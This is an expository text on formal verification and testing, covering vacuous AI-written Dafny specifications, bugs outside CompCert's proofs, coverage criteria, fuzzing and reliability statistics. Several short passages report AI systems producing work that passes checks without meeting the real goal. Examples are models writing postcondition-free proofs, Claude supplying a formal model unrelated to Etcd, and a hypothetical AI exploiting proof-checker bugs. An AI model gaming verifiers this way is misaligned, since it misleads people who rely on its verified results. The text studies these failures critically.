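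A specification can also require almost nothing. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) followed an earlier team's method to have a language model write Dafny programs for 164 short programming tasks, with ten attempts at each. Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, the clause that states what a result must satisfy, so the verifier had checked little more than that the code was well formed and would terminate. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the separate specification.

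Vempaty and colleagues warn against reading the 1.9% as the share of meaningful proofs, because a programmer can also write a good requirement directly into the postcondition. The earlier method also didn't ask for postconditions. They then tested their own system, which requires the reference, and on two sets of tasks, 11% to 15% of its verified programs failed hidden tests. A requirement can refer to the right definition even when that definition is too weak. In one of their examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 passes.

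### The unproved parts of a verified compiler

Proofs about C code are of little use if the compiler produces the wrong machine instructions. The verified compiler CompCert addresses this with a proof in the Coq proof assistant. If CompCert compiles a program that does nothing the C language leaves undefined, the resulting assembly code behaves as the source code does.

Random testing still found bugs in CompCert. Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random C programs and looked for ones that compilers handled wrongly. If two compilers translate the same well-defined program and the results differ, at least one compiler has a bug. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, report that the tests exposed more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 bugs in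 CompCert.

In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) later examined where errors could enter CompCert and two of its variants, and where they had entered. None of the bugs were in the verified parts. Two were in the rules that simplify parsed C code and add type information. Most were in the final stage, an unverified program that expands and prints the assembly instructions. In one variant, this stage printed the instruction "nand" as "and", which reverses every bit of the result. Programs seldom need "nand", and developers found the bug only when they compiled randomly generated code. Another bug made CompCert produce wrong code for copying a block of memory on four processor families, without any warning.

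CompCert's trusted base also includes formal descriptions of C and of each processor's instructions, Coq itself, the program that converts Coq code into OCaml, the OCaml compiler, and the assembler and linker. The proof takes integer division on trust if the processor's hardware or a library does it. If CompCert instead expands the division into simpler instructions, its developers have to prove that the expansion is correct.

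Engineers also cannot always join two proofs into one. Gernot Heiser, the lead designer of the verified kernel seL4, said that compiling it with the verified compiler CompCert "would not give us a complete proof chain" down to assembly code. The two projects use different logics, and nobody can be certain that they give the same C code the same meaning. Heiser considers it safer to compile the kernel with an ordinary compiler and then check the output against the source.

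Monniaux and Boulmé think researchers have given too much attention to exotic risks, such as the conversion from Coq to OCaml, where they found no bugs that affected CompCert's output. They would put more effort into comparing the instruction descriptions with real processors and systematically testing the code that prints instructions.

### Wrong assumptions about the surroundings

Fonseca and colleagues studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. Each stores copies of data on several servers, which follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent. The researchers read the code and ran it on a network and file system they had altered to produce faults that can occur in real ones, such as duplicated messages and incomplete disk writes. They also spent more than eight months searching for errors, including in the protocols, where they found none.

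They found 16 bugs elsewhere. Eleven involved the shim layer, the thin, mostly unverified code that connects the proved code to the network and the disk, and nine of those made servers crash or hang. Of the other five bugs, two were in specifications and three were in verification tools.

Many of these bugs are failures of R ⊆ M. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its shim layer used UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages, so an old update could arrive a second time and overwrite a newer one. Verdi's shim layer erased the old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Another crash began in code that came from the proof. A function in Verdi correctly listed the requests that a lagging server had missed, but it ran out of a kind of memory that the proof treated as unlimited when there were more than 500,000 requests.

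One of the specification bugs was that IronFleet discards duplicate requests but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers already knew of the gap and did not regard it as a bug, because their definition of correct behaviour left the handling of duplicates to the application. A programmer who builds on IronFleet without knowing that definition could still get wrong results.

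For comparison, the researchers sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems and counted 12 protocol bugs among 555. They caution against comparing totals, since the verified systems were research prototypes with far fewer features and users. Still, their long search found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, which is good evidence that the proofs had removed the kind of fault they addressed. The faulty shim layers, specifications and auxiliary tools were typically only a few hundred lines of code, so it is practical to test them thoroughly. The researchers built a test kit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

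### Errors in the proof tools

The worst of the tool bugs made IronFleet's build program, NuBuild, approve any program. NuBuild ran the verifier on each file. If the underlying prover crashed, the verifier printed a line reporting no errors and then a line reporting the crash, but NuBuild read only the first line. The prover could crash in practice because the developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries.

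The program that checks the logic is usually more dependable than the programs around it. In Coq, a proof can come from any search procedure, even an unreliable one, because a small kernel checks the whole finished proof. People have found about one critical bug a year in Coq, but Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that someone would trigger one by accident, notice nothing strange, and so accept a wrong compiler optimisation.

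That argument depends on nobody trying to exploit the bugs. An AI system that searches for any proof the checker will accept might find such a bug. Keles (2026) reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people now discuss new proofs in Lean, another proof assistant, with this possibility in mind.

Developers can test a tool for unsoundness by giving it problems to which the right answer is "incorrect". *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool* describes how Regehr and Livinskii made such problems for Alive2, which checks whether a compiler optimisation preserves a function's behaviour. They generated a random function, altered it slightly, ran both versions and kept the pair only if the results differed. If Alive2 approves such a pair, it has missed an error.

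### The braking proof on a real floor

The condition that lets the example robot accelerate contains numbers for sensor error, cycle time, braking strength and obstacle speed. Somebody has to supply these numbers, and each can be wrong. In every row of the table, the robot starts at 1 m/s with just enough room to meet that row's condition. It accelerates until the controller next runs, then brakes as hard as it can.

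| What the proof assumes | What happens on the floor | Robot's speed on contact |
|---|---|---|
| Distance readings are wrong by at most 0.1 m | A dark, slanted surface produces a reading that is 0.3 m too long | 0.63 m/s |
| The controller runs at least every 0.1 s | Another program occupies the processor, and the controller runs after 0.5 s | 1.17 m/s |
| The brakes slow the robot by at least 1 m/s² | The floor slopes down by 5 cm per metre, and gravity cancels nearly half the braking | 0.73 m/s |
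| Nothing approaches faster than 1.5 m/s | A child runs towards the robot at 3 m/s | 0.53 m/s |

The robot is moving fastest on contact when its controller is delayed, because it keeps accelerating during the delay. An engineer can allow for a longer delay, a steeper slope or a faster child, but some errors have no limit small enough to be useful. A laser range sensor may miss a glass door and measure the distance to the wall behind it, giving a reading that could be metres too long. A monitor can check some assumptions while the robot drives, such as the time between control cycles, but it can't detect an obstacle that no sensor registers.

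The proof also assumes that the program on the robot implements the model. The model uses exact real numbers, while the program rounds them, and a programmer may mistype the formula.

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, raises this kind of objection to plans for proving AI systems safe. The speaker argues that a proof only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the world model matches the real world, and that the time would be better spent studying threats directly. For the braking robot, moving the problem is worthwhile because it replaces a question about infinitely many runs with a few quantities that engineers know how to measure. The objection is much stronger where nobody can say which quantities matter.

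### Two older objections

In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that program proofs could never do for software what proofs do for mathematics. A written proof isn't enough to convince mathematicians of a theorem. They read it, look for gaps, simplify it, generalise it and use the result elsewhere, and this exposes mistakes. The paper illustrates this by quoting notes on the history of set theory, which mention a result that its author withdrew and a claim in which a colleague found an error.

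"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" argues that people won't read and check program proofs the way mathematicians check each other's proofs, because program proofs are too long and dull. It describes a programmer who gives a verifier a 300-line program and returns hours later to a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". It warns that people who believed such a message would remove the safeguards they had built in when they were less sure, so any failure would be massive. It also argues that real programs are too complex to specify well and change too often for their proofs to keep up.

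The usual reply to the argument about readers is that a machine can check the steps instead. A program has checked all 200,000 lines of the seL4 proof, so nobody has to read them all. The studies of CompCert and of the distributed systems support this reply, because almost all the bugs they found were outside the proved code. But the machine checks only M ⊆ S. People still have to examine the specification and the model, and more readers might have caught errors like those at AWS. The complaint about change also remains partly justified, since the seL4 team spent a person-year repairing its proof after a small revision.

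The other objection concerns physical machines. In 1969, the computer scientist Tony Hoare looked forward to proofs of programs, compilers and hardware that would let people predict a program's results with a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". The philosopher James Fetzer, in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), thought that this project confused algorithms with running programs. Mathematicians can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, and predicting what it will do means reasoning about cause and effect. Only experience can support such predictions, and it never makes them certain. Fetzer concluded that no proof can guarantee how a physical machine will perform.

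Someone who reads the guarantee as a conditional claim can accept all of this. R ⊆ M is a claim about the physical world, and engineers support it as they would any other. A bridge designer calculates from an assumed strength of steel, and somebody else tests the steel. Fetzer's argument refutes "this machine cannot fail" but not "if the machine behaves as the model describes, it will not violate this specification". The conditional statement is weaker than it may sound, however, because the proof does not help estimate how likely its conditions are to hold.

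### The debate in 2026

AI systems have revived the dispute by writing more proofs than anyone could read. Keles mentions one verification project for which Anthropic's model Claude wrote a billion lines in Rocq (formerly Coq). In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 paper, responded by restating its thesis in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). They call the release industrial pollution because it competes for the limited attention that mathematicians need to turn a proof into shared knowledge. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman takes a milder position in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has checked, but says this is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them himself.

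The complaint is serious for mathematics, where much of the point is to understand why a theorem is true. It matters less for brakes, because if the stopping theorem is true and its conditions hold, the robot won't hit anyone, even if the proof hasn't helped anyone understand why the theorem is true.

In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) revisits the 1979 arguments as they apply to software. He attributes the new enthusiasm for verification mainly to AI coding, which leaves people understanding their programs less well but makes proofs easier to obtain. According to Aktagon's summary (2026), he thinks AI has weakened the claim that automatic verification is out of reach. He accepts that the step from informal wishes to a formal specification is still unverified, and thinks the 1979 paper's best point is that reliability also requires peer review, reuse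 of proven designs and layered defences. His main criticism is that the paper covered only complete verification and left out the benefits of proving part of a system.

Keles is optimistic about formal verification but finds the phrase "formally verified" close to useless. He argues that the proofs themselves need no outside review, but that the definitions, models and provers do, and these are hard to check. A person can examine the particular failure described in a bug report, whereas a proof covers every execution, and a mistake in any definition behind it can undermine it. This was less of a problem when a proof took years of expert work. People came to trust CompCert and seL4 because the researchers had reputations to protect, reviewers examined the results closely, and other teams built on them. Keles guesses that AI has since multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by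 perhaps a thousand, far more than such methods can handle.

Some evidence supports his concern about models. Tolmach and Klaus describe a benchmark in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a distributed database that uses the Raft protocol. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. The formal models that leading AI models wrote for this benchmark scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the actual program. Gaps also arise when human programmers write code from a formal specification. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, notes in its post *finding bugs in raft implementations* that such code is only as solid as the assumptions of whoever wrote it.

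As one remedy, Keles discusses proving properties of the compiled machine code instead of the source code. This removes the compiler and the meaning of the programming language from the trusted base, but leaves the descriptions of the processor and the operating system. He also wants people to name the property they have proved and everything they have trusted, instead of calling software "verified". "The robot never touches a stationary obstacle if its brakes deliver at least 1 m/s²" comes close to this. But he doubts that the parts of a system closest to its users have any single standard of correctness, just as no formula defines a comfortable car seat. To prove that the robot drives considerately, an engineer would first have to define considerate driving.

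## How tests are chosen and judged

A proof about the braking robot holds only for its model. A test needs no model because it runs the robot itself, with its compiled code, whatever wear its brakes have, and a laser beam that hits a real wall or passes through a real glass door. A test can expose faults like CompCert's misprinted "nand" instruction, which a proof about the source code cannot reveal. But each test is only one of the real system's possible executions, so what testing reveals depends heavily on which tests people choose and how they judge the results.

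### The parts of a test

To test a system, a person chooses an input, runs the system, observes what it does and reaches a verdict. Suppose a tester puts a crate on wet concrete, 4 metres in front of a robot, and orders the robot to drive towards the crate at 1 m/s. The crate, the water and the order are the input. A camera films the gap between the robot's bumper and the crate as the robot drives. The robot passes if it stops before the gap closes.

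A fault can escape at any of these points. The tester may never think of testing on wet concrete. The tester may run the controller on a desktop computer, where no other program competes for the processor and delays the brakes. A single photograph taken after the robot has stopped would not show a bump followed by a roll backwards. A tester who checks only that the robot stopped will pass a robot that stopped because it hit the crate.

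### Choosing inputs

Random inputs can cover cases that neither the programmer nor the tester thought of. If they are drawn from the operational profile, the probability distribution of the situations a system meets in use, the results can also be used to estimate the system's reliability. But software that expects structured data rejects most random inputs before they reach much of the code, so many tools use the results of earlier tests to guide the choice of later ones. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) describe two such tools for Java in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. Randoop builds sequences of calls, extends the valid ones and abandons the invalid ones. EvoSuite keeps a population of tests, alters and recombines them, and favours those that come closest to running code that no test has run yet.

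Engineers can also search directly for failures. In a simulator, an engineer can score each run by the smallest gap between the robot and a pedestrian, change the pedestrian's speed and starting point slightly, and keep the changes that shrink the gap. This finds collisions much faster than random draws if small changes in the input usually cause small changes in the gap. But the search can get stuck on a near miss when the inputs that cause a collision are quite different.

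Fault injection means causing faults on purpose, for instance by unplugging a sensor or delaying a message. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) propose it, among other methods, for driverless cars as a form of accelerated stress testing. It is particularly useful for testing the assumptions behind a proof. The braking theorem assumes that the controller runs every 0.1 seconds. By loading the processor with other work, an engineer can find out what happens when the controller runs only every 0.5 seconds, without waiting for that delay to occur in the yard.

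### Fuzzing

Fuzzing is random testing on a large scale. In its most common form, it uses a record of the code that each input reaches. Suppose the robot receives commands by radio, and a small program called a harness passes each message to the decoder. The fuzzer starts with a few valid messages and repeats these steps, often thousands of times a second:

1. Pick a saved message and change it at random, perhaps by flipping a bit or deleting a byte.
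2. Run the decoder on the new message and record which branches it takes.
3. If the decoder crashes, keep the message as evidence of a bug.
4. If the run reached code that no earlier message had reached, add the message to the saved ones. Otherwise, throw it away.

The fourth step greatly reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose some faulty code runs only when a message begins with the letters MOVE, and the decoder checks those letters one at a time. Four random bytes spell MOVE about once in 256⁴ tries, or 4.3 billion. At 1,000 runs a second, that takes about 50 days on average. A fuzzer that saves its progress needs to find only one new letter at a time. If each change replaces one of the four bytes with a random value, one change in 1,024 supplies the next letter. The fuzzer always works from its best message so far, so it spells MOVE in about 4,100 runs on average, which takes about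 four seconds.

If the decoder compares all four letters in a single instruction, a message with three correct letters reaches no new code, so the fuzzer has to guess all four at once. Symbolic execution can solve for the letters directly, so some tools combine it with fuzzing.

### Coverage criteria

Coverage also gives testers a way to decide what to try next and when to stop. Statement coverage is the share of a program's executable statements that the tests have run. Branch coverage, also called decision coverage, is the share of the outcomes of its decisions. Take this line from the robot's controller:

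```
if (obstacle_near or sensor_fault) and moving:
    apply_brakes()
```

One test that triggers the brakes runs every statement. Branch coverage also requires a test that doesn't trigger them. Suppose the programmer typed "and" where the "or" should be. A test with all three conditions true and another with all three false would cover both branches of the faulty code, and both would pass.

Stricter criteria look inside the decision. Modified condition coverage, as Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, define it, requires every combination of the conditions, so a decision with n conditions needs 2ⁿ tests. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is cheaper. For each condition, it requires a pair of tests which show that changing this condition alone changes the outcome. DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software, required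 MC/DC for the most critical programs, and its successor DO-178C still does. Four tests are enough for the correct version of the line above:

| Test | Obstacle near | Sensor fault | Moving | Brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | On |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | Off |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | On |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Off |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the obstacle, 2 and 3 only in the sensor fault, and 1 and 4 only in the movement. A decision with ten conditions would typically need 11 tests for MC/DC, compared with 1,024 for every combination. MC/DC would also expose the mistaken "and", because the faulty code wouldn't brake in one of the required tests, where the robot is moving and has a sensor fault but no obstacle nearby. But these criteria only measure coverage of code that exists, so if the programmer forgot about sensor faults altogether, none of them would require a test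 with one.

A program can satisfy all of these criteria and still be wrong:

```
if distance > speed * speed / (2 * braking):
    accelerate()
else:
    brake()
```

Suppose a tester sets the speed to 1 m/s and the braking strength to 1 m/s², then tries obstacle distances of 4 metres and 0.3 metres. The code correctly accelerates at 4 metres and brakes at 0.3 metres, and these two tests achieve full statement coverage, branch coverage and MC/DC. But the code checks only the braking distance, so it wrongly accelerates when the obstacle is between 0.5 and about 0.654 metres away. To find this error by testing single distances, the tester must choose one within that 15-centimetre range and know how the code should respond there.

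A complete drive exposes the fault immediately. If the robot starts 4 metres from a wall at 1 m/s, accelerates at 0.5 m/s² and decides every 0.1 seconds whether to brake, it first brakes 1.58 metres from the wall. It is then moving at 1.85 m/s and needs 1.71 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 0.52 m/s.

### How well coverage predicts fault finding

Tests can't find a fault in code they never run, so low coverage is a clear warning. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether high coverage means the tests are good.

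Inozemtseva and Holmes made 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs by drawing at random from each program's own tests. The suites had fixed sizes, from 3 to 3,000 tests. To measure how well a suite finds faults, they used mutants, which are copies of the program with one small change, such as a reversed condition. A suite kills a mutant if at least one test in the suite fails on that mutant. Across suites of all sizes, coverage and the share of mutants killed rose together, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.95. Among suites of the same size, the correlations dropped, typically to low or moderate values. For one program, a date and time library, they fell to nearly zero.

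Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps find poorly tested parts of a program but is a poor target. Stricter coverage criteria predicted fault finding no better than statement coverage did, so the researchers suggested that the MC/DC requirement for aircraft software might raise costs without necessarily improving quality. However, their random test suites seldom reached very high coverage, which is where some earlier studies had mainly found a benefit. Their result is therefore weak evidence against requiring 100% coverage.

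Holmes later wrote a paper with Chen and colleagues rejecting this way of controlling for size. Developers write tests to exercise behaviour, not to reach a target count, and the number of tests grows as a result. Because size and coverage rise together, holding size fixed weakens the correlation between coverage and faults found, even if coverage is what helps find them.

They also found a statistical trap in later work that asked whether a suite detects one particular real fault. If a share p of the suites detects it, and coverage or a similar score follows a normal distribution, the correlation between the two cannot exceed

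r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p)),

where z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The maximum is about 0.8 when half the suites detect the fault, and only 0.58 when nine in ten do. A perfect relationship can therefore look like a mediocre one.

Chen and colleagues compared ways of choosing tests using 231 real faults in Java programs. They went through the existing tests in random order, kept each one that added coverage, and compared these with the same number of tests chosen at random. The tests chosen for coverage found the faults more often. Once coverage was complete, further tests chosen to kill mutants found still more faults.

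The evidence on whether higher test coverage goes with fewer bugs in released software is mixed. According to *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026), Kochhar and colleagues found no significant correlation between coverage and post-release bugs across 100 open-source Java projects. *Causal Inference for the Effect of Code Coverage on Bug Introduction* (Schulte, Fraser and Herbold, 2026) cites an earlier study by Mockus and colleagues, in which higher coverage went with fewer defects in two systems. Such correlations are hard to interpret because complicated code is both harder to test and more likely to contain bugs. Schulte and colleagues have registered a plan to separate these effects in 20 JavaScript and TypeScript projects.

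*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examines 101,123 tests written by 11 language models. When the models were given correct code, those with higher average branch coverage also wrote tests that caught more real bugs (correlation 0.86), but the relationship was weak among test suites from a single model. When the code already contained the bug, coverage was almost useless for predicting whether the tests would find it. In one case, a faulty function treated two identical pieces of text as different because they were stored in different formats. The model treated this as the intended behaviour and wrote a test that required it.

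### The oracle problem

That test ran the faulty code and still passed, because the model was wrong about what the correct result was. An oracle is whatever determines whether an outcome is acceptable, and the oracle problem is that a good one is often hard to find. For example, someone checking whether a route planner has found the shortest path usually doesn't know what the shortest path is.

The simplest partial answer is an assertion, such as "the commanded speed is never negative" or "the program does not crash", which is easy to check on every run. Assertions catch only violations of the properties somebody thought to write down, and a robot can drive into a wall without violating either of these.

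Another way to judge a test result is to compare the outputs of two implementations, as Yang and colleagues did with C compilers, so that nobody has to know the correct output. But if both programmers misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way, the programs will produce the same wrong output.

Metamorphic testing needs only one implementation. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. If we mirror a scene from left to right, the robot should steer the opposite way, and if we move an obstacle closer, the robot shouldn't choose a higher speed. In Donaldson's database example, a query for all the rows in a table should return the same rows as three separate queries combined, for the rows where "c > 5" is true, false and unknown. If a row is missing, the database has a bug. Metamorphic tests can miss errors that still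 produce the expected effect. A robot that ignores all obstacles and drives straight ahead passes both robot tests.

### From formal methods to fuzzing

Donaldson came to this problem from formal methods, his main field from 2003 to 2015. His longest project there was GPUVerify, which tried to prove that programs for graphics processors have no data races. A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory location in no fixed order and at least one of them writes to it. GPUVerify checked an arbitrary pair of threads and over-approximated the effects of all the others. It handled most of the programs in public benchmark collections, but when it couldn't find the invariants it needed, it reported a possible race that looked just like a real one.

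When Donaldson gave talks about GPUVerify, people often asked whether they could trust the compiler. His student Christopher Lidbury then built a generator of random test programs, which found more than 50 bugs in graphics processor compilers, most of which were commercial. Donaldson calls this a revelation, because there were no false alarms to explain away and the developers fixed the bugs he reported.

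He turned next to compilers for shaders, the programs that draw images on a screen. The language definition leaves the precision of arithmetic loose, so a shader has no single correct image. His team's tool, GraphicsFuzz, rewrote a shader in ways that should not change its meaning, for instance by adding code that never runs, then ran both versions on the same device and compared the images. A large difference pointed to a compiler bug. The tool found bugs in every combination of graphics processor and driver that the team tried. One bug let a malicious web page viewed on a Samsung phone capture the contents of other browser tabs.

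Donaldson sees the oracle problem as the link between the two fields. Random inputs are easy to generate, but recognising a wrong output requires the kind of reasoning about meaning that formal methods rely on. A metamorphic relation is a partial specification, and the claim that a rewrite preserves a shader's meaning is a small theorem about the language. He doesn't think fuzzing replaces proof, because it gives no guarantees and the number of bugs it finds depends partly on how many bugs earlier testers missed. A fuzzer may find nothing because the software is excellent or because its oracle is poor.

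### Simulation, scenarios and field tests

For the stopping robot, the oracle is easy but the inputs are hard, because they include the floor, the light and everybody in the yard. A simulator lets engineers try thousands of these situations overnight without hurting anyone. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) describes a trade-off in which less exhaustive methods can handle more complex systems with greater realism. Simulation can be more realistic than the simplified models that formal verification often needs, and it takes less time and effort than real-world trials. Programs that check assertions during each run can act as oracles.

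But a simulator is also a model. If its author left out the way laser light passes through glass, the simulated robot will stop for every glass door, though a real one might not. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues, 2024) reports that robot developers prefer real-world experiments because current simulators don't reproduce physical effects well enough.

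Scenario-based testing examines how a system behaves in particular situations, in a simulator or on a test track. An engineer might write "a person steps out from behind a parked van", then vary the person's speed, the distance and how wet the ground is. According to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li and Sifakis, 2025), some methods for driverless cars copy patterns in traffic statistics, while others use measures of risk to create extreme situations. Either way, someone has to describe the situation first, so a list of scenarios about people and vans won't include the flight of steps that the robot's sensor can't see.

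Field testing takes place where the system will work, so it can reveal things that nobody described. Caldas and colleagues distinguish tests on a duplicate of the system from tests on the one in service, which are closest to reality but can endanger people or expose private data. They also describe bringing field recordings back to the laboratory, where developers can replay a strange event in simulation. Dangerous events are rare in field tests and hard to repeat. A month of testing in the yard may not include a single child running towards the robot, and it would be irresponsible to arrange this deliberately.

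### Simulated miles and the missing coverage theory

Developers of driverless cars often publish the distance their software has driven. Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for his work on model checking, rejects simulated distance as evidence of safety. 肖 (2026), in *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, an interview for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, asked him about American claims of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. He replied that such a figure is technically meaningless unless the company relates it to real driving and states the weather, roads and vehicle configuration.

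His deeper objection is that engineers need a coverage theory to show that their tests include every possible kind of dangerous situation. He says that conventional software has a mature coverage theory but driverless cars have none, so there is no scientific basis for declaring a robotaxi safe. He estimates that driving consists of about 15 manoeuvres. Engineers can verify each one separately, but they also have to verify the combinations, which is harder. There are 759,375 possible sequences of five manoeuvres, even without varying the traffic. Sifakis has an interest in the subject, since he became chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of CaoCao Mobility, a Chinese robotaxi company, in June 2026.

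He is right about the miles. A simulator could reach the same total by repeating one empty stretch of motorway 10 billion times. But he gives conventional software too much credit. The braking code above had full coverage and still drove the car into the wall, and researchers still dispute how much coverage predicts. Software testers do have a finite list of statements and branches, so they can at least identify the code they haven't run, but nobody has such a list of what can happen on a street. Miles on real roads avoid part of this objection because situations turn up about as often as they do in ordinary traffic, but the cars have to drive far enough to meet the rare ones.

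## What failure-free running shows about reliability

How far a car must drive in testing, or how many times a robot must stop, depends on how rare its failures have to be. If the tests resemble real use, a short calculation gives the number of runs needed.

### The 3/p bound

Suppose that each run fails with probability p and that no run affects any other. One run passes with probability 1 − p, so n runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p need so many passes that a system failing with probability p would have at most a 5% chance of producing them:

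(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so

n ≈ 3/p.

If a robot completes 300 test approaches without a collision, its testers can claim with 95% confidence that it collides in fewer than one approach in 100. To claim fewer than one in 1,000, they need 3,000 approaches without a collision. In general, showing at this confidence that the failure rate is below p takes about 3/p runs without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7/p runs, and two raise it to about 6.3/p.

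According to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), 95% confidence in a bound on the failure rate means that if the rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is easy to mistake for a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the bound. To calculate that probability, an assessor must first judge how likely each failure rate was before the tests, and a proof can affect that judgement.

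### A fault that a thousand tests miss

The braking rule assumes the controller runs every 0.1 seconds. Suppose one control cycle in 10,000 overruns because another program is using the processor. Most overruns do no harm, because the robot is far from any obstacle or has already begun to brake. An overrun causes a collision only if it falls on the last cycle in which the robot can start braking in time. Each approach to an obstacle has one such cycle, so the robot collides in one approach in 10,000.

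If a fault makes a robot collide on one in 10,000 approaches, a thousand test approaches will miss it about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). To have a 95% chance of seeing a collision, testers need about 30,000 approaches, which take 500 hours at one minute each. If they stop at a thousand and the owner runs 20 of these robots, each making 100 approaches a day, there will be a collision every five days on average.

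An engineer who logs the length of every control cycle can find the same fault much sooner. The controller runs ten times a second, so an overrun occurs about every 17 minutes, and 50 minutes of driving give a 95% chance of recording one. But the engineer has to know that cycle length matters, and can learn this from the proof, because one of its conditions is a maximum time between decisions.

### One failure in a billion hours

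Critical systems on civil airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that this is not unreasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year lifetime, a system that just met the requirement would still have a probability of about 0.1 of causing at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

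By the 3/p bound, testers would need 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours to support the claim. That is about 340,000 years on one unit, or 340 years on a thousand units running in parallel.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it runs for 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails. Waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years with one unit and 114 years with 10,000.

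Reliability growth models extrapolate from the failures that testers have already seen and fixed, but this approach can still take impractically long. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug and on fewer than 0.1% after they had removed six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement once they had removed 23 bugs, but the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to find.

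Littlewood and Strigini found a similar pattern in test data from a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the system had been tested for 22 times its estimated mean time to the next failure. By the 130th, the estimated mean time was almost four times as long, but total testing time had grown to 70 times the new estimate. Testing reveals the faults that cause frequent failures early, so later repairs remove faults that caused few failures and improve reliability less.

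Faster tests help only if the system receives inputs slowly. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day would need 16 months of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so there is no idle time between inputs to skip.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what an observer with no earlier opinion about the failure rate should believe. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another t hours is

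t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a thousand failure-free hours, a system therefore has a 50% chance of running another thousand without failure, and only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. For the system to have an even chance of running the next 10⁹ hours without failure, the observer has to watch it run without failure for 10⁹ hours first. Better statistics cannot shorten this time, because the difficulty is a lack of evidence.

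Both papers conclude that nobody can demonstrate such reliability by testing before a system enters service, but neither says that engineers can't achieve it. Littlewood and Strigini think that an organisation could achieve it and not know until its product had been in use for a very long time.

Aviation guidance quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* leaves out methods for predicting software reliability because their results did not deserve confidence, whereas IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding safety level. Another part of IEC 61508 notes how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and worries that people who merely follow a standard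 will miss opportunities to reduce risk. His argument for quantifying reliability is a good one for modest targets, since 30,000 simulated emergencies are enough to test a reactor's shutdown system to one failure in 10,000 demands.

### Driverless cars

Road deaths are rare enough to cause the same difficulty. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. According to Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover it.

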